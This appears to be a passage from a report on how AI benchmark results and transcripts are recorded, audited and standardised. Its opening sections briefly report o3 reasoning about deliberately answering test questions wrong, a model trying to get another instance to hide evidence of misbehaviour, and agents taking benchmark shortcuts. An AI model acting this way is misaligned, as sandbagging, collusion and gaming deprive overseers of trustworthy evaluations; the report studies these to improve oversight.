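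Scanning transcripts is fairly cheap. UK AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100. The actual cost would probably have been lower, because the 90 were failed runs that had used their full token budget.

### What even a full transcript can miss

Some behavior is visible only in a model's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrong on purpose because it might be penalized for doing too well. Without the reasoning, its wrong answers would look like a lack of knowledge. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but outside evaluators don't always get this. UK AISI's scanners didn't cover the reasoning even where it existed. A report should therefore state whether the transcripts contain the raw reasoning, a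 summary of it, or neither.

The software that writes the log should also run where the agent can't alter it, because the agent may try to hide what it did. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which a model tried to get another instance to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these cases, but warned that if future models seem to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. Finding no misbehavior in a set of transcripts is therefore weaker evidence than confirming a case of it.

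### Objections to keeping and publishing the record

Publishing items and answers makes them more likely to end up in training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that publication also makes it easier for developers to filter out known items and lets outsiders investigate suspected leaks. This seems too optimistic for a benchmark that depends on secret items, since a developer may not filter them out. The paper also accepts held-out sets, access for verified researchers, and release after a delay. Another compromise is to publish only an anonymous number for each item and whether each model got it right. Readers could then make paired comparisons and spot items that strong models fail, but they couldn't read those items to check them for errors.

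The same paper acknowledges that release takes work, but the responses already exist once the evaluation is over. The remaining work is mostly converting, checking and uploading the data. A shared format would reduce that work and make results from different publishers easier to combine.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to analyzing transcripts. One objection is that better benchmarks would make this analysis unnecessary. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, and the faults in τ-bench suggest that designers also miss ordinary mistakes.

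Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. They are responding to the argument that only results matter, so an agent that finds an unexpected route has still succeeded. An agent that copies an official fix from a project's history may be useful when a fix exists, but its score is weak evidence that it can repair a new bug.

Models make mistakes as readers too, so they are good enough to choose which transcripts people should read, but not to replace human readers. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behavior in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, though their own results are mixed. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty airline tasks but also flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than spending the money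 on extra runs. UK AISI's experience supports this, because about 30% of any further runs of B4 would probably have been refusals too, and the pass rate alone would not have revealed them.

### What to state about transcripts

A short record can cover what the evaluator kept and what people found in it. This example is for an invented coding benchmark with 500 tasks and one run per task:

| What to state | Example entry |
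|---|---|
| What is kept | all 500 transcripts, with the grader's input and decision; a summary of the model's reasoning, but not the raw text |
| Protection | a separate machine writes the log, and the agent has no access to it |
| For how long | as long as anyone displays the score, and at least three years |
| Who can read it | item-level results are public; independent evaluators can request the transcripts, with personal data removed |
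| How many were read | people read 60 failures and 60 successes chosen at random; a named model scanned all 500 with a published rubric |
| Error rates | people found shortcuts in four of the 120; the scanner flagged three of those and two others |
| What was found | 20 confirmed shortcuts among 350 successes; five correct answers that the grader had rejected |
| Effect on the score | 70% as first graded, 67% after corrections |

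Confidential or hazardous content may justify restricting who can read the transcripts, but an evaluator can usually still complete the other rows of the checklist. If the company that built the model can review or block the findings, the report should disclose this. For example, METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol and said the review had not changed its conclusions.

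Three years is only a suggestion, but the period should be long enough for others to find faults in the benchmark. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after the benchmark's release. Readers who accept shortcuts as legitimate can use the last two rows to add the 20 runs back and get 71%.

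## Existing reporting templates and how fully reports meet them

An evaluator who wants to publish a full record of a benchmark run can start from an existing template. Among the older templates, model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a model, its intended uses and its limits. Datasheets describe a dataset, and BetterBench, from 2024, is a checklist for benchmark quality. None of these is a template for describing a score, so a company can complete a model card and still publish a table of percentages without stating the harness, the budget or the number of attempts.

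Newer templates deal with the evaluation or the score itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, from August 2025, is a checklist for the documents that companies publish with new models, usually called model reports or system cards. In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) presents software that assembles records of scores from public data. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, which contains advice for organizations that test other people's models. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also make commitments about how they evaluate models.

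The table compares these templates on the seven checklist questions, which cover the capability claimed, the exclusions, the human comparison, the budget, the sample, the freshness of the items and the record of the runs. It also includes the contamination form that Angulo and colleagues proposed.

| Template | Who fills it in | Attached to | Questions covered | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
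| Model card | developer | model | capability and exclusions, in general terms | nobody |
| Datasheet | dataset's creators | dataset | where the sample came from | nobody |
| BetterBench | benchmark's builders or reviewers | benchmark | how the benchmark was built and documented | nobody |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | developer or hired evaluator | each evaluation in a model report | capability, human comparison, budget, sample; one example item from the record | nobody |
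| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | evaluator | evaluation | mainly capability, exclusions, budget, sample, record | nobody |
| Evaluation Cards | software, from public data | score | parts of all seven, though its automatic checks cover fewer | nobody |
| The international network's document | outside evaluator | evaluation | all seven, mostly as advice on running the test | nobody |
| Contamination form | whoever reports the score | score | budget, sample, freshness | nobody |
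| EU Code, safety chapter | company that signs | model | at least the validity and reproducibility of evaluations | companies that sign |

### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

The authors of *STREAM (ChemBio)* come from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, among others, and they consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Their standard applies to benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

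| Group | Criteria | Example of what the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | the number of items and how the graders worked |
| Model elicitation | 3 | the exact model version and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | the uncertainty and the number of runs |
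| Baseline performance | 5 | who the human testers were, or why there were none |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | what evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Three criteria apply only if people grade the answers, three only if a model does, three only if there is a human baseline, and two only if there isn't. An evaluation with one kind of grader therefore has at most 23 criteria to meet.

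A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partially satisfies, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report earns half a point on one criterion if the company states whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. It earns the full point if the company also gives the relevant score ranges, justifies them, and states whether it chose them before or after the run.

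The standard includes a model answer for this criterion. In it, an imaginary evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in troubleshooting laboratory work, since science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score would be only weak evidence of the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a company that sees the score first may be tempted to choose a threshold that makes the score look reassuring.

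The information has to be in the model report itself. A company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. Companies can leave out hazardous details without losing points if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

The scoring covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A company could earn full marks for a thorough description of a badly flawed evaluation, although readers could then see the flaws. The standard also isn't sufficient for studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, or for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Angulo and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover contamination either. The standard's authors think they could extend it fairly easily to other risks, such as cyberattacks.

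### Guidance for people who run evaluations

NIST's draft covers an evaluation from the choice of objective to the published result. For the final stage, it recommends analyzing the results statistically, sharing details and data (including transcripts), and qualifying claims so they don't go beyond what the test can support. The guidance is voluntary. The international network was still linking to the January draft in July, so there was probably no final version by then.

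The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its document builds on the NIST draft and is written for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

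The most useful addition is its advice on tuning. Evaluators often try several prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. If they use the same items for tuning and for the final score, they may choose settings that happen to suit those items, and the score will be too high. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests splitting the items into three separate sets:

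- two to five items for trying things out by hand;
- 70 to 80% of the items for tuning;
- 20 to 30% of the items for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning.

With 500 items, the split would leave only 100 to 150 for the final score, so the 95% margin on a score of 83% would be 6 to 7 points instead of about 3. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says a very large benchmark doesn't need such a large tuning set. A report should state how many items the evaluators used for tuning, because "500 items" could otherwise mean either the whole benchmark or the part that produced the score.

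The network also advises evaluators to keep complete logs, including those of any model that graded the answers, and to label each run as debugging, tuning or final. They should record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. If a model remarks that it seems to be in a test, they should report that, because it might behave differently in real use. An evaluator could follow the advice to keep logs without publishing any of them.

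The EU Code is the only one of these templates that commits companies to anything. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As the international network notes, an appendix to the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three things:

- Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test was supposed to measure. An agent that copies an official bug fix from a project's history undermines it.
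- External validity means that the result carries over to conditions outside the test. It is in doubt if patches pass the tests but maintainers would reject them.
- Reproducibility means that someone else can get the same result with the same method. They can't attempt this if the company leaves out the harness or the settings.

A company therefore needs many of the same details to show that it meets the Code, whichever template it uses to record them.

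### Identifying a score

Suppose that a website reports a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The score could be for the full benchmark, a smaller version or one subject within it. Ghosh and colleagues replace the single name with a path of up to five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Entry for this score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | benchmarks with a common subject or origin | MATH |
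| Composite | a collection published under one name, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | one dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | a part of the benchmark | advanced math |
| Metric | the scoring rule | accuracy |

Another model's score on all of MATH-500 would have a different path, so readers could see that the two results aren't directly comparable. The software also treats names such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as the same model. This helps bring scattered results together, but treating the dated version "gpt-4-0613" as another name for GPT-4 could hide a difference between versions.

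The software then adds four signals to help readers interpret a score:

- Reproducibility: does the record include the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens? For agents, it should also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.
- Completeness: how many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have an entry?
- Provenance: did the score come from the model's developer or from someone else, and what known risks does the benchmark carry?
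- Comparability: do scores for the same model and path differ by more than 5% between set-ups or between reporting organizations?

The reproducibility signal sets a low standard because two settings are not enough to repeat a run, as the record for FrontierMath Erdős shows. The comparability signal uses the same 5% threshold for every benchmark and ignores chance, so small benchmarks will trigger it more often than large ones. Ghosh and colleagues intend the signals to show readers what is missing, and don't turn them into grades or rankings. One interviewee in a policy role remarked on how much time the system saves when reviewing results.

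### What published reports leave out

Ghosh and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric path, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic reproducibility fields. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside evaluator reported results for the same model and benchmark, developers filled in none of the basic fields, and outside evaluators filled in an average of 16.6%.

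These figures cover only the records that the software could collect. A developer may have stated the temperature in a footnote that never reached the database, and some models don't let users set a temperature. The gap between developers and outsiders could also be partly due to how the results entered the collection, since evaluation software, unlike a table in a blog post, can export its settings automatically.

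The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, or three of the 28. This finding needs more caution because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark card, the source of much of this information. The median benchmark therefore had no card, and its low score may reflect the missing card more than the benchmark's own paper. One of the empty fields, on whether a benchmark is still maintained, accepts only information that someone volunteers.

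The audit also found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Few people would test an obscure model twice, but this means that readers usually have nothing to check a score against. In 94 (51.9%) of 181 groups where several organizations reported the same metric, the results differed by more than 5%. Readers can tell from such a difference that the set-up might matter, though not which organization is right.

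#### The most detailed model reports of 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three came out before the standard, so the comparison shows what companies reported without it.

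Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partially by at least one company in some evaluation, and eight of these were met fully. No company met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing the elicitation fully and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusions. Single evaluations met far fewer criteria. The best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partially, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

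The companies also left out different things. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

The same test shows why a change of format needs an explanation. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its older model o1, using questions with one correct choice. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to select every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader who saw only the two identical scores would have missed the improvement.

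Three reports from 2025 can't show how companies report now, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed.

#### Budgets in three kinds of document

Angulo and colleagues looked at a wider range of documents. For each one, two outside coders examined the first capability score in the main text, even if the document described a later evaluation better. This rule was meant to capture typical practice. They marked eight items as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable. For three of the items, the shares of documents with full reporting were:

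| | System cards (12) | Benchmark papers (19) | Outside evaluators' reports (7) | All (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation budget | 0% | 21% | 14% | 13% |
| Results by group | 0% | 63% | 43% | 39% |
| Whether anyone can generate new items | 0% | 21% | 0% | 11% |

The standard for "fully reported" is lenient. A document could meet it for the elicitation budget without giving any limit on tokens, money or time. It had to identify the harness and give at least two of four other details: the harness version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluators combined them. Since 92% of documents gave at least some information about elicitation, the description is usually incomplete rather than missing.

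The researchers predicted that system cards would report budgets more often than benchmark papers, but found the opposite. They suggest this is because a system card covers dozens of evaluations in limited space, which leaves little room to describe the method of each. If so, a short standard record for every score, perhaps in an appendix or a data file, would help more than a longer main text.

#### Borrowed comparison scores

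Model reports often include scores for other companies' models in their tables. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined where those scores came from in 40 reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Only eight reports reran the other models under the same set-up. Twenty-two took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight of the 40 included an evaluation by an outside party.

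A table with copied scores can mix results from different set-ups, as the first comparisons of Astra and Sol on ARC-AGI-3 did. Copying is sometimes the only option, for example when a model is no longer available, so Türkoğlu recommends marking the copied scores. The report on Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, took the better approach of rerunning every comparison model with in-house evaluation software.

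The study was mainly about whether companies test the features they present as new. Only 19 of 73 such claims had a controlled comparison with and without the feature, and only four reports mentioned more than one training run. Repeating the training of a large model can be too expensive, but a company can still state that its result comes from a single run. Scores from a single run describe one trained model and don't support a claim that the training method reliably produces that result.

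Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random from 64 eligible papers linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. Another 80 models in the library had no linked paper, so reporting across all open-weight models may well be worse.

### When auditors disagree about the same report

An audit of reports is itself a measurement, so its results depend on whether different auditors would give the same answers. Reed and colleagues discussed their disagreements and occasionally settled them by vote. Angulo and colleagues also measured the agreement between their two coders with a version of Cohen's kappa:

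κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of documents on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The version used in the audit gives partial credit when the two codes are close, such as "partly reported" and "fully reported".

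Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items. For comparison, when one coder coded five documents twice, kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.84.

Some of the low values are due to rare disclosures. Suppose that two coders read 100 documents and agree on 90 of them. Kappa can still be high or low:

| Disclosure | Both mark "present" | Both mark "absent" | They disagree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
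|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Rare | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the second row, each coder marks five documents as "present", but never the same ones. They agree on the other 90 documents only because both usually write "absent". Two people who each marked five documents at random would agree about as often. The 90% agreement therefore isn't evidence that the coders can recognize the disclosure when it is there, although the low kappa doesn't prove that they are careless.

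Angulo and colleagues added a second measure of agreement, Gwet's AC2, because rare categories affect it less than kappa, and set 0.6 in advance as the minimum. For three types of contamination, kappa was between 0.00 and 0.31 but AC2 was between 0.77 and 0.89. The coders mostly agreed that the documents didn't mention these types. An audit could include a few documents known to contain the rare disclosures, to test whether coders would find them.

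Rarity doesn't explain all the disagreement. Agreement (AC2) was only 0.43 for results by group and 0.50 for acquired contamination, where a model finds the answer during the test. In 10 of 18 disagreements about acquired contamination, the coders differed on whether the question applied to the evaluation, even though the researchers had sent them both the same written clarification.

These disagreements can change the headline figures a great deal. One of the paper's authors, who had not coded any documents, settled the disputed cases and got 39% for results by group. Depending on how the disputes were settled, that figure could have been anywhere from 14% to 51%. The 13% for elicitation budgets is also uncertain, because the coders disagreed about whether 11 documents had identified the harness clearly enough. The author counted all 11 as partly reported, but a more lenient judge might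 have counted some as fully reported.

Much of the difficulty was in deciding how much detail is enough. Kappa across all items rose from 0.46 to 0.56 when the researchers combined "partly reported" and "fully reported" into one code, but only to 0.49 when they combined "partly reported" with "absent". (All three figures are higher than any single item's kappa because mixing common and rare items lowers the agreement expected by chance.) *STREAM (ChemBio)* could have the same problem, since its half points depend on a similar distinction. Its wording was clarified after five people scored two reports with a late draft, which should help.

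A checklist is easier to audit if it asks for specific facts instead of posing a broad question. Auditors have to use judgment to decide whether the elicitation budget is "fully reported", but two auditors should usually agree on whether a report names the harness, its version, the token limit and the number of attempts. Readers can then decide how many of those facts they need. The evaluators should fill in the checklist, because they know which harness the test used and don't have to infer it from the report.

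In Türkoğlu's audit, two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements. The first two models' agreement (kappa) was between 0.73 and 0.88 on fairly factual questions, such as whether a company had rerun the comparison models, but only 0.30 on whether a report described its training data well enough for someone to rebuild the mixture. A script confirmed that the quotations supporting the answers were in the reports, but no person checked the coding, and language models can agree because they make the same mistakes. As with transcript scanners, people should check a random sample, and the audit should report the agreement for each question.

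## Arguments for and against a common reporting standard

A common reporting standard would be a fixed list of facts that every publisher includes with every score, in the same format. It wouldn't require anyone to run particular benchmarks, although some objections to standards are really objections to such a requirement.

### What a shared format would add

Ghosh and colleagues argue that inconsistent reporting prevents readers from comparing results across sources, noticing what a report omits, and tracing a broad claim to its evidence. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a short standard summary of each evaluation, because it finds current reports weak on reproducibility, accessibility and accountability.

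Meta's Llama 4 models from 2025 show how requiring the exact model version for every score could matter. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Under such a requirement, Meta would have had to list several versions or make a false statement, which outsiders can challenge much more easily than an omission.

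A standard would also help readers interpret missing scores. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compared Indian models with leading models from elsewhere and often found no score. They couldn't tell from the public record whether the developer had not run the test, had kept the result private, or had considered the test irrelevant. They warn against treating a missing score as evidence that a model lacks a capability. A reporting form with a separate entry for each explanation would remove much of the doubt.

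Researchers can find more mistakes when they have more information, as ISED points out, and the faulty tasks in τ-bench are an example. Buyers and regulators need the information to judge whether a test is relevant to their own decision. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), 18 organizations ask for documentation of whether a benchmark can detect such disparities, and for results broken down by protected group. With that information, a housing agency could see that a good general score doesn't show whether a model steers buyers.

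### Cost, empty forms and false reassurance

A model release can include dozens of evaluations. If there were 40 and each record took two hours to complete, the standard would add 80 hours of work, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. This would burden a small laboratory more than a large one. The best reply is that the evaluation software already stores many of the required facts. If it filled in the settings and a person spent 20 minutes on the rest of each record, the total would drop to about 13 hours.

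Authors may also fill in checklists without much thought. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to confirm that they have disclosed details such as their training methods and computing resources. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that someone who invented the results could tick "yes" on every item, so the checklist "verifies intention, not execution". The same is true of REFORMS, a more thorough 32-item checklist for science that uses machine learning. At NeurIPS 2024, a language model helped authors compare their answers with the text of the paper, which can reveal missing statements but cannot show whether the statements are true.

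This is a good argument against relying on self-reported answers, but a weaker one against asking for specific facts that an auditor can check against the logs, such as the number of attempts.

An honest, complete report can still describe a bad test. NFHA found that the most important choices in its housing evaluation concerned what to measure, and warns that a well-run evaluation can still miss the most serious harms. A reporting standard can't prevent this, and may make it worse if readers take a tidy report as evidence that the test was good. It can reduce the risk by having evaluators explain why they chose the benchmark and what it can't detect. People also need to check the raw results. In NFHA's test, manual checks found made-up content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

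### Changing systems and strategic behavior

Reporting fields that suit a chatbot may not suit an agent that works for three days with helper agents. ISED supports templates but wants them to stay flexible, because rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Revising the standard over time, as medicine does, would partly address this. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) recounts that the CONSORT checklist for clinical trials came out in 1996 and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. AI would need revisions far more often, but version numbers would let readers see which rules applied.

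Publishers could also game a standard by doing well only on the fields it includes. If it required them to report the number of attempts in the final run but not earlier trial runs, a company could tune its model on the test items and truthfully report one attempt. No list of fields can prevent every trick, but occasional outside audits would make this behavior riskier, and each revision of the standard could close gaps that auditors had found.

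Branford and Kraft argue that popular benchmarks already steer research toward goals set by a few rich institutions, and favor English and Western knowledge. Researchers who work on less common languages then get little recognition. A standard that required everyone to report the same benchmarks could strengthen this effect.

Requiring developers to describe whichever benchmarks they choose would do less harm. It could even help with another problem that Branford and Kraft identify, which is that ordinary users have to trust scores they can't audit or contest. Compliance would still burden small groups more, which is a reason to keep the required part short.

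### What to withhold, and from whom

Companies may not want competitors to see their prompts and scaffolds, which can be expensive to develop. A company can still report well if it states that it used a private scaffold, gives the budget and number of attempts, and lets an auditor inspect the rest.

Secrecy about financial ties is harder to justify. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed not to disclose OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark until OpenAI released its o3 model, whose launch publicity included a FrontierMath score. Readers needed to know about the funding to judge that score. ISED lists conflicts of interest among the things evaluators should always disclose.

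The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post, which ISED published, makes maximum transparency the default, but evaluators may withhold datasets with dangerous content, findings that would help an attacker, and test items that could leak into training data. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, they can describe how they created and checked it, and perhaps include invented examples.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, had to apply such principles to a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems on eleven categories of hazard. On average, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. Both ISED and MLCommons distinguish between audiences:

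| Audience | ISED's advice | MLCommons' policy |
|---|---|---|
| The public | purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty, limits and conflicts of interest | each system's overall results; results by hazard and by type of attack for all systems combined; the scoring rubric and the grader's error rates |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and auditors | more sensitive information, under controls | the full evidence, including prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records |
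| Developers | detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | the general cause of a failure, but not the test items |

They differ most on how much detail developers should get. ISED wants developers to have enough to repair their systems. Maple and colleagues worry that a developer who sees the test items will fix only those failures and score better without making the system safer. Both concerns are reasonable, and an evaluator could address them by sharing some failures for repair and keeping separate items for the next test.

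Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. This didn't always lead to more secrecy. Child-safety experts advised that publishing each system's results on child sexual exploitation would help organizations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future versions.

For now, MLCommons withholds each system's results by hazard because they aren't accurate enough. The benchmark has only 24 original prompts per hazard. If a system gave unsafe answers to 20% of 24 independent prompts, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. The automatic grader adds errors, at a rate still above MLCommons' target. Without the results by hazard, someone choosing a model for a counseling service can't see how each one handles prompts about self-harm, but unreliable rankings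 could lead that person to the wrong choice.

The value of tiered access depends on who is given access. Maple and colleagues mention that an MLCommons member organization has reviewed how the consortium implemented the attacks. This is better than no review, but an auditor with no connection to MLCommons would be more convincing.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

#### Clinical trials

CONSORT is the closest thing to a long-running test of a reporting standard. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations that covered 16,604 randomized trials. Their main comparison was between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that did not. For each item, they calculated

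ratio = share of reports with the item in endorsing journals / share in other journals

If 30% of reports in other journals included an item, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that about 54% did in endorsing journals. These were some of the results:

| What the report should describe | Ratio | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers concealed upcoming treatment assignments | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
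| How they chose the number of participants | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background and reasons for the trial | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 outcomes. Five differences were statistically significant: the first four in the table and an overall completeness score. The three large gains were in technical details that matter for judging bias but are easy to leave out. The nearest equivalents for a benchmark are probably the harness version, the number of attempts and how the evaluators chose the items.

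None of the 50 evaluations was a randomized experiment, so the endorsing journals may have had better editors or authors. Endorsement also varied, since some journals required a completed checklist while others only recommended CONSORT. Three of the review's five authors led the CONSORT group and a fourth worked for it, which they disclosed. The case for other checklists is weaker. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes an inconclusive review of nine other reporting guidelines.

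Clinical trial reports have become more complete. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* covers 21,041 trials. On average, reports included 27.3% of CONSORT items in 1966–1990, 33.9% in 1990–2000 and 57.0% in 2010–2024. CONSORT may have contributed to this increase, but so may many other changes in medical research. Only 16.1% of all the reports described how researchers put the random assignment into practice, so widespread endorsement of CONSORT has not been enough to ensure complete reporting.

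#### Requests that nobody checks

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence, from animal research, about asking for a checklist without checking it against the manuscript. In the trial, the journal *PLOS ONE* randomly selected about half of 1,689 manuscripts and asked their authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist for animal studies, stating the page on which each item appeared. Trained reviewers who didn't know which authors had received the request then assessed the 672 accepted papers.

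No paper in either group met all the requirements. The median paper met 36.8% of the applicable requirements without the request and 39.5% with it. Compliance improved significantly on only one of the checklist's 38 parts, how the animals were kept, where it rose from 52.1% to 74.1% of papers. The median time that manuscripts spent in the editorial office also rose, from six days to nine.

The trial could have missed modest gains, since Hair and colleagues designed it to detect increases of about 20 points in individual items. In an extra analysis without a significance test, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group reported whether the animals were randomly assigned, compared with 29.1% in the other group. Still, that is a small improvement for a long form. Hair and colleagues suggest stricter editorial policies or a focus on fewer, more important items.

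According to *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, reporting of randomization, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much between 2013 and 2015 at *Nature*, which had a mandatory checklist, as at *Cell*, which had none. The comparison used only 80 articles, and the two journals may have differed in other ways. Help with writing may not be a substitute for enforcement. In a randomized trial, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave authors templates with the required items built in and found no reliable improvement (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*).

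Completed checklists can also be wrong. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 randomly chosen trials from journals that publish authors' checklists. Six used the wrong version of the form. Of the other six, only one had a checklist that fully matched the paper on six core items. Twelve papers are too few for a reliable rate, but Blanco and colleagues reasonably worry that a completed form gives editors false confidence. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found similar mismatches in animal research, though only three of its papers came with a checklist.

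#### Machine-learning conferences

Computer science has less evidence, and most of it is self-reported by authors. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) studied a checklist used at language-processing conferences. Reporting rose on eight of ten items after the checklist was introduced, but researchers had checked the earlier papers by hand, while authors supplied the later answers. If some authors ticked "yes" too readily, the real improvement was smaller. Rates then barely changed over the following year, differing between conferences by at most 2.2% on average.

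Most reviewers at two of those conferences found the checklist somewhat or very useful. At NeurIPS in 2019, only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a submission, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the questions were different.

#### How far the comparison carries

Benchmarks are easier to report fully than clinical trials because software runs most of the test and can record the settings, whereas a medical researcher has to describe what people did in a hospital. Exporting that record could prevent many of the kinds of omissions that CONSORT, the reporting guideline for clinical trials, relies on authors' memory and effort to prevent.

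The main disadvantage of a common standard is that many AI results never go through a journal. A company can publish a score on its own website, where no editor can send it back. AI systems also change much faster than the design of clinical trials, so a checklist has less time to become familiar. And these studies measured whether papers contained certain information, not whether readers then made better decisions.

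The medical evidence suggests that a standard can improve reporting of specific technical facts, but that a long form nobody checks will probably achieve little. It also gives some reason to think that journals and other gatekeepers need to do more than endorse a template.

### Designs that answer the objections

Several designs could reduce the costs of a standard, though each leaves something unsolved:

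| Design | Objections it helps with | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Short required core, with optional fields | cost, aging fields | publishers may stop at the core |
| "Unknown" and "withheld" as valid entries, with a reason | guesswork, commercial secrecy | publishers may overuse them |
| Tiered access | leaks, hazardous detail, commercial secrecy | the public has to trust the auditors |
| Machine-readable records that software fills in | cost, careless entries | a person still has to explain the purpose and limits of the test |
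| Explain-or-comply rule | rigid fields, new kinds of test | weak explanations, unless someone reviews them |

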